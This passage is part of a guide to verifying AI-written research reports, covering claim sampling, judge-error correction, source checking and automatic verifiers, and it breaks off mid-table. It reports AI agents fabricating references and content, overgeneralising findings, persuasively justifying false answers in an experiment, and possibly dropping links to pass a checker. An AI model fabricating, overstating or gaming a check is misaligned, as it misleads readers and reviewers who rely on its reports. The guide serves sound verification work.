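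*Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) also uses an AI system's scores to help choose which transactions the auditor checks. The auditor needs fewer checks if the scores predict the errors well. If the scores are useless, the method eventually stops relying on them, and the result is still valid. The weights are the weak point when applying this method to reports, because a transaction has a recorded dollar value, while a claim's importance is the reviewer's opinion.

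When a few items account for most of the total weight, auditors check all of them and sample the rest. In the earlier example, the 20 key claims have a loss of 100 each, compared with 2 for each of the others, and account for 85% of the total weight, so sampling among them would make little sense.

#### Whole sources

The reviewer can also pick sources at random and check every claim that cites them. This saves time on claims that share a source, so four hours would cover about 50 cited claims, from 19 of the 60 sources, instead of 40 claims picked one by one. Election auditors similarly recount whole batches of ballots, as *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California (2009)* describes.

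The drawback is that claims from one source may be right or wrong together, because the agent misread the page or the page is unreliable. Each extra claim from the same source then adds less information. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the sample size by

1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the number of claims per source and r is the correlation between errors in claims from the same source. With 2.7 claims per source, a correlation of 0.1 makes the 50 claims worth about 43 separate ones. A correlation of 0.5 makes them worth only 27. Checking whole sources is therefore worthwhile if the correlation is below about 0.15.

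Nobody seems to have measured this correlation for deep research agents. Zhao and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.1 between errors in neighbouring facts and almost none between facts further apart, but their biographies were not written from sources, so none of the errors came from misreading one. In the worst case, all five errors in the report come from one page. A reviewer who drew 19 of the 60 sources would then miss them all 68% of the time, compared with 23% for a reviewer who drew 40 of the 160 cited claims individually.

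#### Deciding when to stop

Stopping early when a check is going well makes a flawed report more likely to pass. Suppose 20 of the invented report's 200 claims are wrong, and the reviewer plans to check 40 and accept the report if at most one is wrong. The report has a 6% chance of passing. If the reviewer also accepts it whenever the first 20 claims checked are all correct, that chance rises to 13%.

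In Dodge and Romig's double sampling, the inspector takes a small first sample, accepts the batch if the result is very good, rejects it if the result is very bad, and takes a second sample if it falls in between. The plan sets the sample sizes and limits in advance so that the chances of wrongly accepting the batch at each stage add up to the permitted risk. Double sampling usually required over 10% less inspection than a single sample, and sometimes as much as 50% less.

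Shekhar and colleagues use a more flexible method called a confidence sequence. The auditor recalculates the range of possible error rates after every check and can stop as soon as the range is narrow enough, because the formula accounts for repeated looks. Ordinary confidence intervals don't, so a reviewer who uses them should fix the sample size before starting.

If the rule is that all 40 sampled claims must be right, the reviewer can always stop safely at the first error, because the report has already failed. If 20 of the report's 200 claims are wrong, the reviewer will find the first error after about ten checks on average, or one hour. Stopping there gives the reviewer only a rough idea of how many errors the report contains.

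### Using a sample to correct an automatic judge

An LLM judge can compare all 160 cited claims with their sources in minutes, but its mistakes make the resulting error rate unreliable. A human check of 40 claims is more trustworthy but less precise. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to combine the two. The human sample measures how far the judge's error rate is off, and the reviewer subtracts the difference:

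corrected rate = judge's rate for all claims − (judge's rate in the sample − human's rate in the sample)

Suppose the judge marks 32 of the 160 cited claims as unsupported, or 20%. The reviewer then checks a random 40 of them without looking at the judge's verdicts:

| | Judge: unsupported | Judge: supported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer: unsupported | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| Reviewer: supported | 3 | 29 | 32 |
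| Total | 10 | 30 | 40 |

The judge flagged 25% of the claims in the sample and the reviewer flagged 20%, so the judge overstates the error rate by five percentage points. Subtracting those five points from the judge's 20% rate for the whole report gives a corrected rate of 15%, or 24 claims. The reviewer's sample alone would have suggested 20%, or 32 claims. The corrected figure is lower because the judge flagged a larger share of claims in the sample than in the whole report, which suggests that the sample happened to contain more than its share of errors.

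The correction also narrows the margin of error from about 11 percentage points to 8. Without the judge, the reviewer would have to check about 57 claims to get the same margin. The margin narrows because the judge's mistakes are rarer than the errors it is looking for, so the effect of those mistakes is easier to measure.

A poor judge can make the margin of error wider. If the judge had made ten mistakes in the sample instead of four, with eight false alarms and two missed errors, the margin would be about a fifth wider than with no judge. That accuracy is realistic, since the cheap judge in *DEER* disagreed with people on 23% of claims. *PPI++ (2023)* fixes this problem by giving the judge's verdicts less weight when they are less informative. The reviewer multiplies both of the judge's rates by a number λ, usually between 0 and 1. When λ is 0, only the human sample counts. According to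 *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation? (2026)*, the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the judge is biased.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives rules of thumb based on simulations. The squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones should be at least 0.4 for the judge to be worth using, and below 0.2 the judge is too poor to help. The first judge above scores 0.52, and the one with ten mistakes scores 0.18. Arawjo's software requires at least 15 human labels to calculate anything.

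An older correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, uses two error rates of the judge. Sensitivity is the share of unsupported claims that it catches, and specificity is the share of supported claims that it passes. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation (2026)* gives the formula, which in this setting is:

corrected rate = (judge's rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

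With the figures in the table, sensitivity is 7 ÷ 8 and specificity is 29 ÷ 32, so the corrected rate is 13.6%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows why it is risky to measure the judge once and use the same figures for every later report. The formula's denominator measures how well the judge separates good answers from bad. When Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, the denominator was 0.38 for one model's answers and only 0.09 for another's. Using one model's figures for the other can make the worse model look better. A reviewer should therefore check a new sample from each report, or at least one for each AI system that writes them.

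None of these corrections shows which claims are wrong. In the example, the reviewer knows that about 24 cited claims lack support and has found eight of them.

### When the sample contains an error

It is a mistake to fix the errors in the sample and then approve the report, because the sample represents the claims nobody checked. One error in 40 sampled claims suggests about four more among the other 160. It also raises the upper limit on errors in the whole report, at 95% confidence, from 12 to 20.

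Auditors have to project errors in this way. In a PCAOB example, an auditor who finds $3,000 of overstatements in a sample of one twentieth of the items estimates $60,000 for all of them. The auditor then adds any errors found in items checked in full. Similarly, a reviewer who finds one error in the 20 key claims and three in a random 30 of the other 180 would estimate 18 errors in those 180 and 19 in the whole report, then compare that total with the number the reader can tolerate.

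The cause of an error matters as much as the number of errors. If the agent took a figure from the wrong year of a statistical table, the reviewer should check every claim that uses that table. The PCAOB similarly tells auditors to consider whether a misstatement came from carelessness, a misunderstanding or fraud. A fabricated source is more worrying than a rounding error because the agent may have invented other material too.

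After finding an error, the reviewer has three options:

- Widen the check. This makes sense when the errors are few or have a common cause. The reviewer checks all the claims that could share the cause, then draws a new sample from the rest. In Dodge and Romig's plans, widening means checking everything that remains. If an editor did this with every report of 200 claims that failed a 40-claim check, and corrected all the errors, the reports would contain no more than about 1.6 errors on average, however many the authors had made. Authors who make many errors would rarely pass the first check, so nearly all their reports would get a full one.
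- Return the report. This is better when the sample suggests more errors than the reviewer has time to find. The author should have to recheck the whole report, and not only the claims that the reviewer marked. When it comes back, the reviewer needs a new random sample, because the author knows which claims were in the old one and the revision may have introduced new errors. Resubmission also gives a bad report another chance to pass. A report with ten errors has a 10% chance of passing a clean-sample check once, but a 27% chance of passing at least one of three if the author changes nothing.
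- Reject the report. If ten of the 40 claims are wrong, about 40 more errors are probably waiting in the rest. Finding them would take most of another 16 hours, and the conclusions may have to change once they are corrected. Starting again from the sources could well be quicker.

The reviewer should choose the limits for each option before drawing the sample, because someone who has spent several hours checking and found two errors can easily decide that they were minor and that the report deserves to pass.

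## Checking one claim against its source

The sampling arithmetic is valid only if the reviewer judges every sampled claim correctly. Judging them correctly is hardest when the link works and the page is on topic and contains the right keywords, so it helps to follow the same steps each time.

### The procedure

1. Write the claim so that it stands alone. Replace words like "they" or "this increase" with what they refer to, and keep any conditions attached.
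2. Open the source and confirm that it is the one the report names. Note its date and version, since a free draft may differ from the published article.
3. Find the passage and read what surrounds it.
4. Compare the claim with the passage on quantity, unit, population, time, certainty and causal wording.
5. If the source repeats someone else's finding, open the original and go through steps 2 to 4 again.
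6. Record a verdict together with the passage behind it.

Searching the page for a number or an unusual word usually finds the passage quickly, and software can do some of this work. If the search finds nothing, the reviewer has to read the relevant parts in full before deciding that the source doesn't support the claim. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) looked at mistakes by trained judges who compared AI-written answers with cited passages. Some judges missed statements in the middle or at the end of passages, even though the passages were typically only 500 to 1,000 characters long. Occasionally a judge accepted a sentence that the passage didn't support, possibly because they relied on their memory of the topic.

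Reading only the start of a source can make a supported claim look unsupported. In *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (Cochran, 2026), software checked the cited claims of two AI systems. When a programming error cut each source passage to its first 1,500 characters, the software rated 19% of one system's claims as supported. With the full passages, it rated 54% as supported.

Step 5 catches errors like KPMG's 55% figure, which trade articles repeated although KPMG's own survey seems to contradict it.

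The comparison in step 4 requires the most judgement. Four of the examples below come from *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), a census of errors by AI medical scribes (programs that write up a doctor's notes from a consultation). The unit example comes from *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025), and the causal example is invented.

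| Compare | Source | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Up to two 500 mg tablets, four times a day | 500 mg up to four times a day |
| Unit | Odds 4.85 times as high | Nearly five times more likely |
| Population | Cancer in the patient's grandmother | Cancer in the patient's mother |
| Time | "Last December" | December 2025, which the patient's age rules out |
| Certainty | A choice between two antibiotics | Two prescriptions issued |
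| Causal wording | Cities with electric buses had cleaner air | Electric buses made the air cleaner |

The unit example is easy to miss because the loose wording is in the paper's own abstract, which compares how often AI-written and human-written summaries contain broad generalisations. If 20% of the human summaries contained one, odds 4.85 times as high would mean that 55% of the AI summaries did, which is 2.7 times the human rate.

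Peters and Chin-Yee looked for three ways in which AI summaries broaden a finding: dropping a quantifier, so that "75% of patients" becomes "patients"; changing a result from the past tense to the present; and turning a description into a recommendation. Dropped quantifiers were the most common in the models for which the paper gives a breakdown. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that people took unqualified present-tense findings to apply more widely than findings in the past tense or with the word "might".

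### A worked example

Suppose a report on AI tools for researchers contains the sentence "They overgeneralise scientific findings in 26–73% of cases", with a link to Peters and Chin-Yee. The link works, the paper is about this subject, and both numbers are in the abstract, but the abstract gives them for only three of the ten models the researchers tested.

| Record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim, standing alone | AI chatbots overgeneralise scientific findings in 26–73% of cases |
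| Source and version | Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025, penultimate draft |
| Passage | Abstract: "overgeneralizing in 26-73% of cases", referring to three models (DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B) |
| Other evidence | Results: Claude models, −1% to 20% |
| Matches | Quantity, unit |
| Differences | Population: three of ten models. Time: the newest were tested in March 2025 |
| Verdict | Partly supported |
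| Matters to the reader? | Yes, if the reader is choosing between tools |
| Suggested wording | In tests up to March 2025, three of ten AI models overgeneralised in 26–73% of cases |
| Reviewer and date | Name, day of the check |

A second reviewer can repeat this check in a minute or two and see what to dispute. Annotators for *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025) worked similarly, selecting up to three source sentences that gave the strongest evidence for or against each claim.

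Reading beyond the abstract also explains the odd figure of −1%. Peters and Chin-Yee took the share of summaries with a broad conclusion and subtracted the share of originals that already had one, so a negative figure means broad conclusions were less common in the summaries. For ChatGPT-4o, the difference was 45% (65% minus 20%) with a simple instruction and 60% with an instruction to avoid inaccuracies. ChatGPT-4o's low figure came from the simple instruction, though the abstract could give the impression that the whole range came from models told to be accurate.

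### Verdicts and how to count them

| Verdict | Meaning | In the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | The source states or directly implies the whole claim | Correct |
| Partly supported | The source backs only part of the claim, or a weaker version | Error in the strict rate, correct in the lenient one |
| Contradicted | The source is incompatible with the claim | Error |
| Not found | The reviewer searched the whole source and found nothing either way | Error |
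| Source unavailable | The reviewer could not read the source | Left out, but reported |

This gives a strict error rate:

(partly supported + contradicted + not found) ÷ (all claims − source unavailable)

The lenient rate leaves "partly supported" claims out of the numerator. The strict rate includes them, which fits the definition of citation accuracy used so far, since a partly supported claim goes beyond its source.

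How partial support is counted can affect the error rate more than anything else in the calculation. In the study by Thakur and colleagues, judges gave 6,742 verdicts on answers from 45 AI systems. They found full support in 2,752 cases, partial support in 1,652 and none in 2,338. The error rate is 35% if partial support counts as correct and 59% if it counts as an error. The researchers gave it half weight, which makes the rate 47%.

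Other studies define these verdicts differently. *InsightRAG* (2026) counts partial support as support, and references it can't verify as unsupported. *SemanticCite* (2025) has an "uncertain" verdict. Its example is a claim that vitamin D prevents all cases of osteoporosis, where the cited source describes varying effectiveness. Under the definitions above, the source contradicts that claim. "Uncertain" is better kept for sources that the reviewer can't interpret and an expert needs to read.

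Suppose a reviewer checks 40 cited claims and finds 27 supported, five partly supported, one contradicted, four not found and three with unavailable sources. Among the 37 claims with available sources, the lenient failure rate counts only the contradicted and not-found claims, which gives 5 ÷ 37, or 14%. The strict rate also counts the partly supported claims, which gives 10 ÷ 37, or 27%. If the three unavailable sources also failed to support their claims, the strict rate would be 13 ÷ 40, or 33%. Publishing all five counts lets readers calculate the rate they need.

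### Claims without a single readable source

If a claim has no citation, the reviewer first looks for one nearby, as described earlier, and then searches for evidence within a fixed time. If the search finds a source, the record should show that the reviewer supplied it. Results for uncited claims belong in a separate count, because a missing citation lowers citation coverage, not citation accuracy. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, show the difference with a three-sentence answer in which one sentence is fully supported, one is partly supported and one is uncited. With half weight for partial support, the answer scores 75% over the two cited sentences and 50% over all three.

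Failing to find evidence for an uncited claim doesn't show that it is false. In the web check by Wang and colleagues, Gemini's reports averaged 87 statements, of which four were wrong and 16 unknown. Counting the unknown statements as errors would raise the error rate from 5% to 23%.

A claim that combines several sources needs one check for each part and another for how the report combines them. To check "Cities that switched have saved money", the reviewer could list each city with its saving, the years covered and the costs included. If four cities saved money and one didn't, the claim is only partly supported, even if the report gives all five figures correctly.

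When one sentence has several citations, the reviewer should judge them together before judging each alone, as the annotators for *MedCite* (2025) did. If "Electric buses cost more to buy but less to run" cites one source for the price and another for the running costs, the reviewer should count it as one supported claim. It was enough for Thakur and colleagues to have judges read only the first citation for each sentence, but that method would have rated this claim "partly supported".

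If a source is paywalled, the reviewer can look for a free version, use a library or ask whoever commissioned the report to obtain the passage from its author. A subscription journal may be the best source available, although Onweller and colleagues counted paywalled pages as links that don't work. The abstract is enough if it states the claim and the reviewer marks the check "abstract only", but it may sound more confident than the paper. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that in some fields an AI model rated the main result as stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion section, though the test covered only one model and one publisher.

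### How often reviewers agree

Two reviewers who pass almost everything will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. These are results for pairs of human annotators:

| Study | Items | Verdicts | Agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
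| *Verifiable by Construction* | 70 clinical claims with quotes | Full, partial or no support | 91% | 0.85 |
| Cochran | 100 cited claims | Supported or not | 94% | 0.81 |
| *Who is the Agent to Blame?* | 50 report sentences | Six labels | – | 0.71 |
| *SimInter* (2026), one pair | 105 claims | At least partly supported or not | 93% | 0.20 |
| *SimInter*, another pair | 105 claims | At least partly supported or not | 90% | 0.37 |

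The low values for *SimInter*, a study of simulated users, are largely due to the formula. About 94% of its claims had at least partial support, so chance agreement was around 92% for the first pair. The high values come from favourable conditions. In *Verifiable by Construction*, for example, annotators were given the relevant quote and didn't have to find it.

Most disagreements concern the line between "supported" and "partly supported". In *SimInter*, 32% of the paired verdicts on a claim differed in this way, and one annotator was consistently stricter than the others. If two reviewers divide a report between them, a difference in strictness can look like a difference between chapters. They can reduce this risk by first checking the same ten claims and resolving any disagreements. The annotators in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* did similar calibration tasks before they started.

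The second reviewer should also reach a verdict before seeing the first reviewer's. In the study by Thakur and colleagues, judges agreed with an AI model's verdict 56% of the time when they couldn't see it and 72% when they could, although the questions differed between the two conditions. Trained judges can also be wrong. When another person reviewed a sample of the disagreements between the AI model and the judges who couldn't see its verdict, that person agreed with the original judge in 31% of cases and with the model in 51%.

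### What claim-by-claim checking cannot find

Every claim in the bus report could be supported and the report could still mislead the city. It might leave out the cost of rebuilding depots for charging, or describe four cities that saved money and ignore three that lost it. It might also recommend replacing the whole fleet this year, when its figures only show savings for buses that are already due for replacement. The reviewer wouldn't find these errors by comparing individual sentences with their sources.

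The medical-scribe census shows how a strict check can also favour errors that are easy to settle. Fox and colleagues ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. An AI model searched the notes for errors, and 5,898 suspected errors that it considered important went to a panel of two AI models, with a third to settle disagreements. The panel's instructions were to reject a suspected error whenever it could defensibly do so. It confirmed 618. The table gives five of the 12 categories:

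| Suspected error | Cases | Confirmed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose or measured value | 115 | 37 | 32.2% |
| Fabricated content | 395 | 97 | 24.6% |
| Omitted fact | 1,284 | 78 | 6.1% |
| Text in the wrong section | 887 | 46 | 5.2% |
| Plan or possibility written as done or definite | 552 | 25 | 4.5% |

The panel could check a dose just by comparing it with the transcript. To confirm an omission, it also had to decide that the fact belonged in the note, and it could nearly always have defended leaving the fact out.

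In a review of 40 suspected omissions that the panel had rejected, only one involved a fact that never came up in the consultation. This suggests that the gap doesn't mean most of the suspected omissions were imaginary. The panel had rejected 26 because the fact was unimportant or unnecessary in such a note, and ten because it appeared elsewhere in the note. The other three looked like mistakes by the panel, but a physician later agreed with the panel.

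The researchers also gave one of the panel's models a more lenient instruction: keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. It then confirmed 79.0% of the same 1,295 suspected errors, up from 9.3%. The categories stayed in roughly the same order, but the highest confirmation rate was 1.5 times the lowest, compared with 11 times under the panel. Much of the gap between doses and omissions therefore came from the standard of proof. The panel confirmed omissions it rated as important about as often as other important errors (15.3% against 15.7%), so omissions had a lower confirmation rate mainly because the panel rated fewer of them as important.

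A reviewer who records only indisputable errors will likewise report many wrong figures and few omissions or overstatements, regardless of which do more harm. Omissions made up 23% of the confirmed errors in the census and 54% to 86% in earlier audits by people, although those audits also covered different products and consultations.

Looking for omissions requires a list of what should be there. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) removed known facts from medical notes and found that AI judges did little better than chance at telling the incomplete notes from the complete ones. Detection improved when software first listed the facts in the consultation and then looked for each one in the note. But the two versions of this method caught only 25% and 37% of the incomplete notes, and wrongly flagged 3% and 6% of the complete ones.

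A person can do the same for a research report. Before reading the bus report, the reviewer could list what a sound answer should cover, such as chargers, depots, battery replacement and cities where the switch went badly, and then look for each item. The reviewer can also search for evidence against the recommendation and read the limitations sections of the main sources, which can reveal whether the report selected its evidence one-sidedly. To test the conclusion, the reviewer can list the claims it depends on, assume they are all true, and ask whether the recommendation could still be wrong.

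## Using software to find evidence and screen claims

Much of checking a claim is opening pages and looking for passages, which software does quickly. Four kinds of tool help reviewers, and each leaves a different question unanswered.

| Tool | What it does | Question left open |
|---|---|---|
| Link checker | Tests whether an address works | What does the page say? |
| Built-in attribution | Ties each claim to a passage while the model writes | Does the passage support the claim? |
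| Passage finder | Shows the reviewer the likeliest parts of a source | Is there better evidence elsewhere in it? |
| Automatic judge | Gives a verdict on support or truth | Is the verdict right? |

### Link checkers

A link checker requests each address and reads the code that the server returns. urlhealth, a free program released with *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, adds the Wayback Machine test described earlier and gives each link one of four labels:

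| Label | Server's response | Copy in the archive |
|---|---|---|
| Live | Page found | Not needed |
| Dead | Page not found | Yes |
| Likely hallucinated | Page not found | No |
| Unknown | Anything else, such as a time-out or a block on automated visitors | – |

The researchers gave urlhealth to three models answering 435 expert-written questions. Each model could test its links, replace the ones that failed and test again. The share of links that did not work fell below 1% for all three:

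| Model | Without urlhealth | With urlhealth |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% |

The result for GPT-5.1 may be too optimistic. A second table in the same paper lists 0.6% of GPT-5.1's links as dead and another 1.8% as likely hallucinated, although it may include links that the model proposed and later withdrew. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, ran the checker but kept proposing addresses that the checker had already flagged, and 7.5% of the links in its final answers still failed. A reviewer should run a link checker on the finished report, even if the agent had one.

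The program also labeled 10% to 20% of links "unknown". When Rao and colleagues opened 600 of these links in a real browser, 89% were live or blocked and 11% were dead. At that rate, another 1% to 2% of the models' links would be dead. In the invented report, the program would label 6 to 12 of the 60 sources unknown. The reviewer could open them all in a few minutes and would probably find about one dead page.

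A live link shows only that something exists at the address. The audit by Onweller and colleagues found that working links often fail to support their claims. The urlhealth experiment didn't test support, so a model could have replaced a dead link with an unrelated live page. It could also have dropped the link. GPT-5.1 gave about 46 links per question in the researchers' main test but only 11 when it had the checker. If it kept the claims but dropped their links, a smaller share of its claims had citations.

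References without links have to be looked up in publication databases instead. In *Lab Notes*, Sadeghi and Khajavi describe CiteVerify, their company's tool for this. It searches four academic databases for each reference, and then a language model compares the claim with the abstract, or with the full text if the abstract isn't enough. In 46 AI-written physics reports, the tool found problems with 12 of 725 references, only two of which were complete fabrications. It also judged that the source contradicted the claim in 65 of 3,293 claim-source pairs. The developers don't report how often people agreed with these verdicts.

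### Attribution built into generation

Developers can prevent fabricated references by taking the job of writing them away from the model. Anthropic's *Citations*, a feature for developers who build on its Claude models, works this way:

1. The developer supplies the documents.
2. Software splits ordinary text into sentences.
3. The model writes its answer and adds pointers to the passages it relies on.
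4. Software turns each pointer into the exact words and their location, such as a page number in a PDF.

Anthropic says the feature returns citations only to documents and locations that the developer supplied. The company also says that in its own tests the feature produced more accurate and more complete citations than asking the model to cite, but it gives no figures with that claim.

The reviewer no longer has to search for the passage, but still has to read it. Suppose the bus report says that electric buses cut running costs by 40%, and the pointer leads to a sentence saying that they cut fuel costs by 40%. The claim is wrong even though the quotation is accurate. The pointer also can only lead to text that the agent loaded. If the agent supplied a search snippet instead of the full page, as some of the agents described earlier do, the pointer can't lead to a qualification further down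 the page.

The developers of CiteVerify saw the same limit when they replaced a model-written reference list with a register of sources kept by an ordinary program. Complete fabrications fell from two in 725 references to none in 907, and minor errors fell from ten to two. But the source still contradicted the claim in about 2% of claim-source pairings (86 of 4,611, compared with 65 of 3,293 before).

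### Passage finders and explanations

A passage finder picks out the parts of a source most likely to be relevant to a claim. A common method, BM25, scores each paragraph by the words it shares with the claim and gives rare words more weight.

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared this kind of help with a written explanation. They recruited 162 members of the American public to check answers that an AI system had extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. Each person judged 15 answers, such as where a study took place or what it found. About 30% of the answers were wrong because the researchers had mixed in plausible falsehoods generated by a model. One group received the full article. Instead of the article, a second group received three paragraphs chosen by BM25, and a third received a language model's explanation.

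| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers accepted (calculated) | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Right answers rejected (calculated) | 9% | 16% | 2% |
| Confidence in own judgement (1 to 5) | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Trust in the AI's answers (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

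The differences in accuracy are small enough to be due to chance, which could suggest that explanations save time at no cost. The two calculated rows show otherwise. Let h be the share of right answers that people accepted and m the share of wrong ones. With 30% of answers wrong:

answers accepted = 0.7h + 0.3m

accuracy = 0.7h + 0.3(1 − m)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives 0.6m − 0.3. For the explanation group, the difference is 86.5% − 80.8%, or 5.7 percentage points, so m, the share of wrong answers they accepted, is about 60%. Yet they were as confident as everyone else. In the researchers' own analysis of the wrong answers, this group also did significantly worse than the other two.

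The explanations were unusually likely to mislead because the researchers told the model to justify every answer, including the false ones. The model sometimes objected anyway. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was right. A checker with neutral instructions would probably defend fewer false answers, so the experiment is better evidence of how persuasive a bad explanation can be than of how often real tools produce one. Professional reviewers might also be harder to persuade than people earning $12 an hour for a short task.

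Another experiment, from May 2026, tested people who could not check the answers themselves. Reasoning traces (the working a model writes out before answering) and explanations written afterwards made them more willing to accept answers, whether right or wrong. Only arguments both for and against an answer helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. So if a tool allows it, the reviewer should ask for the best evidence on each side of a claim instead of a justification.

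Specialists can better resist a bad verdict, at least after making up their own minds. In *DeepFact*, Huang and colleagues had experts judge claims with known answers, then showed them an AI agent's verdict and reasoning. Experts who had been wrong switched to the agent's correct verdict in 80% of cases, while experts who had been right switched to its wrong verdict in 17%. Nobody has directly compared judging before and after seeing the software's verdict in this setting, but reviewers lose little by judging first.

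In *VArify*, Lee, Lam and colleagues (2026) describe a tool for food scientists that shows the retrieved evidence before the answer. They chose this order after watching five people use an ordinary chat window with tables of evidence beside it. Those users tended to start from the answer and trust the tables too much. In one example, a user asks why spinach is good for gout, and the software looks up gout but fails to recognise spinach as something to look up. The only sign of this is a missing row in a table. Six researchers later tried the new tool, but the study didn't measure whether they caught more errors. It did find that users can't notice when the software has failed to retrieve evidence unless they already know about that evidence. This limit applies to any tool that finds passages.

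Passages are still the safer aid. If they cut the time per claim by 28%, as they did for Irons and colleagues' participants, the reviewer of the bus report could check 55 claims in four hours instead of 40. The saving could differ for sources longer than a news article. People given passages also rejected more correct answers, perhaps because the supporting text was elsewhere in the article, which is another reason to open the source before recording "not found". For answers that summarised or combined information, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than those with explanations. They were also somewhat more accurate than those with passages, but that difference could be due to chance. It makes sense to read the full source for a synthesis and use passages for places, dates and figures.

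### Automatic judges

Some automatic judges check whether the cited page supports a claim, and others search more widely to decide whether the claim is true. The first kind is far cheaper. The verifier in *DEER* splits each cited page into chunks of about 1,000 tokens (roughly 750 words), picks the two that best match the claim, and uses GPT-5 mini to judge the claim against them, handling up to 20 claims at a time. This costs $0.95 per 1,000 claims, or about 15 cents for the 160 cited claims in the bus report. Its verdicts matched human labels 77% of the time in the sample described earlier, and 88.5% of the time on a second test set, for which the researchers had reversed the meaning of claims or changed their numbers. Such changes are probably easier to spot than a real overstatement.

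DeepFact-Eval, from *DeepFact*, tests claims against the wider literature. It reads the whole report for context, plans several searches and summarises the documents it finds. It then checks each document for details the summary may have missed, and searches again if it still lacks enough evidence. With GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, it costs $1.16 per claim, or $232 for all 200 claims. A person paid $30 an hour who spends six minutes on each claim costs $3 per claim.

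The table compares it with two alternatives on the same test set. GPT-Researcher is a general research agent that Huang and colleagues adapted to check facts, and SAFE is an older checker that relies on search snippets. The last two columns are calculated from the published accuracy, precision (the share of passed claims that are supported) and recall (the share of supported claims that pass).

| Judge | Accuracy | Cost per claim | Supported claims flagged | Unsupported claims passed |
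|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 87.2% | – | 8% | 20% |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 83.4% | $1.16 | 12% | 25% |
| The same, ten claims at a time | 76.3% | $0.21 | 11% | 44% |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | $0.18 | 1% | 78% |
| SAFE | 55.9% | Negligible | 59% | 20% |

GPT-Researcher was the most accurate of the earlier systems, but it passed more than three quarters of the unsupported claims, apparently because it accepted sources as evidence if they were merely on topic. SAFE caught most errors but also flagged more than half of the supported claims. Checking claims in groups of ten cut DeepFact-Eval's cost by 82% and its accuracy by only seven percentage points, but it missed nearly twice as many errors.

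DeepFact-Eval may also have had an advantage on this test. The experts who labelled the claims read its verdicts and changed their labels when they found its evidence stronger. Mistakes that it shared with the experts would have stayed in the labels and counted as correct.

#### Why plain accuracy misleads

When most claims are supported, a verifier can score well without catching any errors. In the *DEER* sample, people found 82 of 100 claims supported, and another 13 had unreadable sources. A program that always answered "supported" would be right 82% of the time, or 94% with those 13 left out, both higher than the actual verifier's 77%.

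The same thing happens with human checkers. If only 10% of the answers in Irons and colleagues' experiment had been wrong, and people had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates, the explanation group would have been the most accurate, at 92%, despite accepting 60% of the wrong answers. The group with the full article would have scored 89%, and the group with passages 84%.

Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging the share of supported claims that the judge passes and the share of unsupported claims that it catches. A program that always answers "supported" scores 50%. But even balanced accuracy can hide the difference that matters most to a reviewer, as Do Rosario and Atef found in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (October 2026). They tested two judges on 495 claims from 11 collections with human labels: Jev, which returns only a verdict and a probability,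 and GPT-6 Astra, a large general-purpose model from OpenAI. They also tested a combination in which Astra judged only the claims for which Jev's verdict was uncertain.

| Judge | Balanced accuracy | Unsupported claims passed | Cost per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 73.3% | 23.2% | $0.05 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 73.8% | 14.1% | $8.93 |
| Jev, with uncertain claims sent to Astra | 74.1% | 19.2% | $2.92 |

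The balanced accuracies are too close to rank, but Jev passed many more unsupported claims than Astra. The combination cost a third as much as Astra, and missed more errors than Astra but fewer than Jev. Jev's uncertainty probably contributed little to the result, because sending a similar share of claims to Astra at random gave a balanced accuracy of 73.4% for $2.81, and the sample was too small to show that this was worse than choosing claims by uncertainty. Both researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, which sells claim checking and so has an interest in cheap judges. They disclosed this and released their data, and several of their results count against the combination.

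Jev's probabilities were more useful for ranking claims than for showing when Jev was wrong. Jev gave a randomly chosen supported claim a higher probability of support than a randomly chosen unsupported one 87% of the time. But its confidence was higher for a correct verdict than for a mistaken one only 72% of the time. A reviewer can start with the claims with the lowest probabilities, but can't assume that those with high probabilities are supported.

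### Screening the invented report

Suppose 10 of the 200 claims in the bus report are wrong. A judge flags 80% of the wrong claims and, by mistake, 10% of the right ones:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 8 | 2 | 10 |
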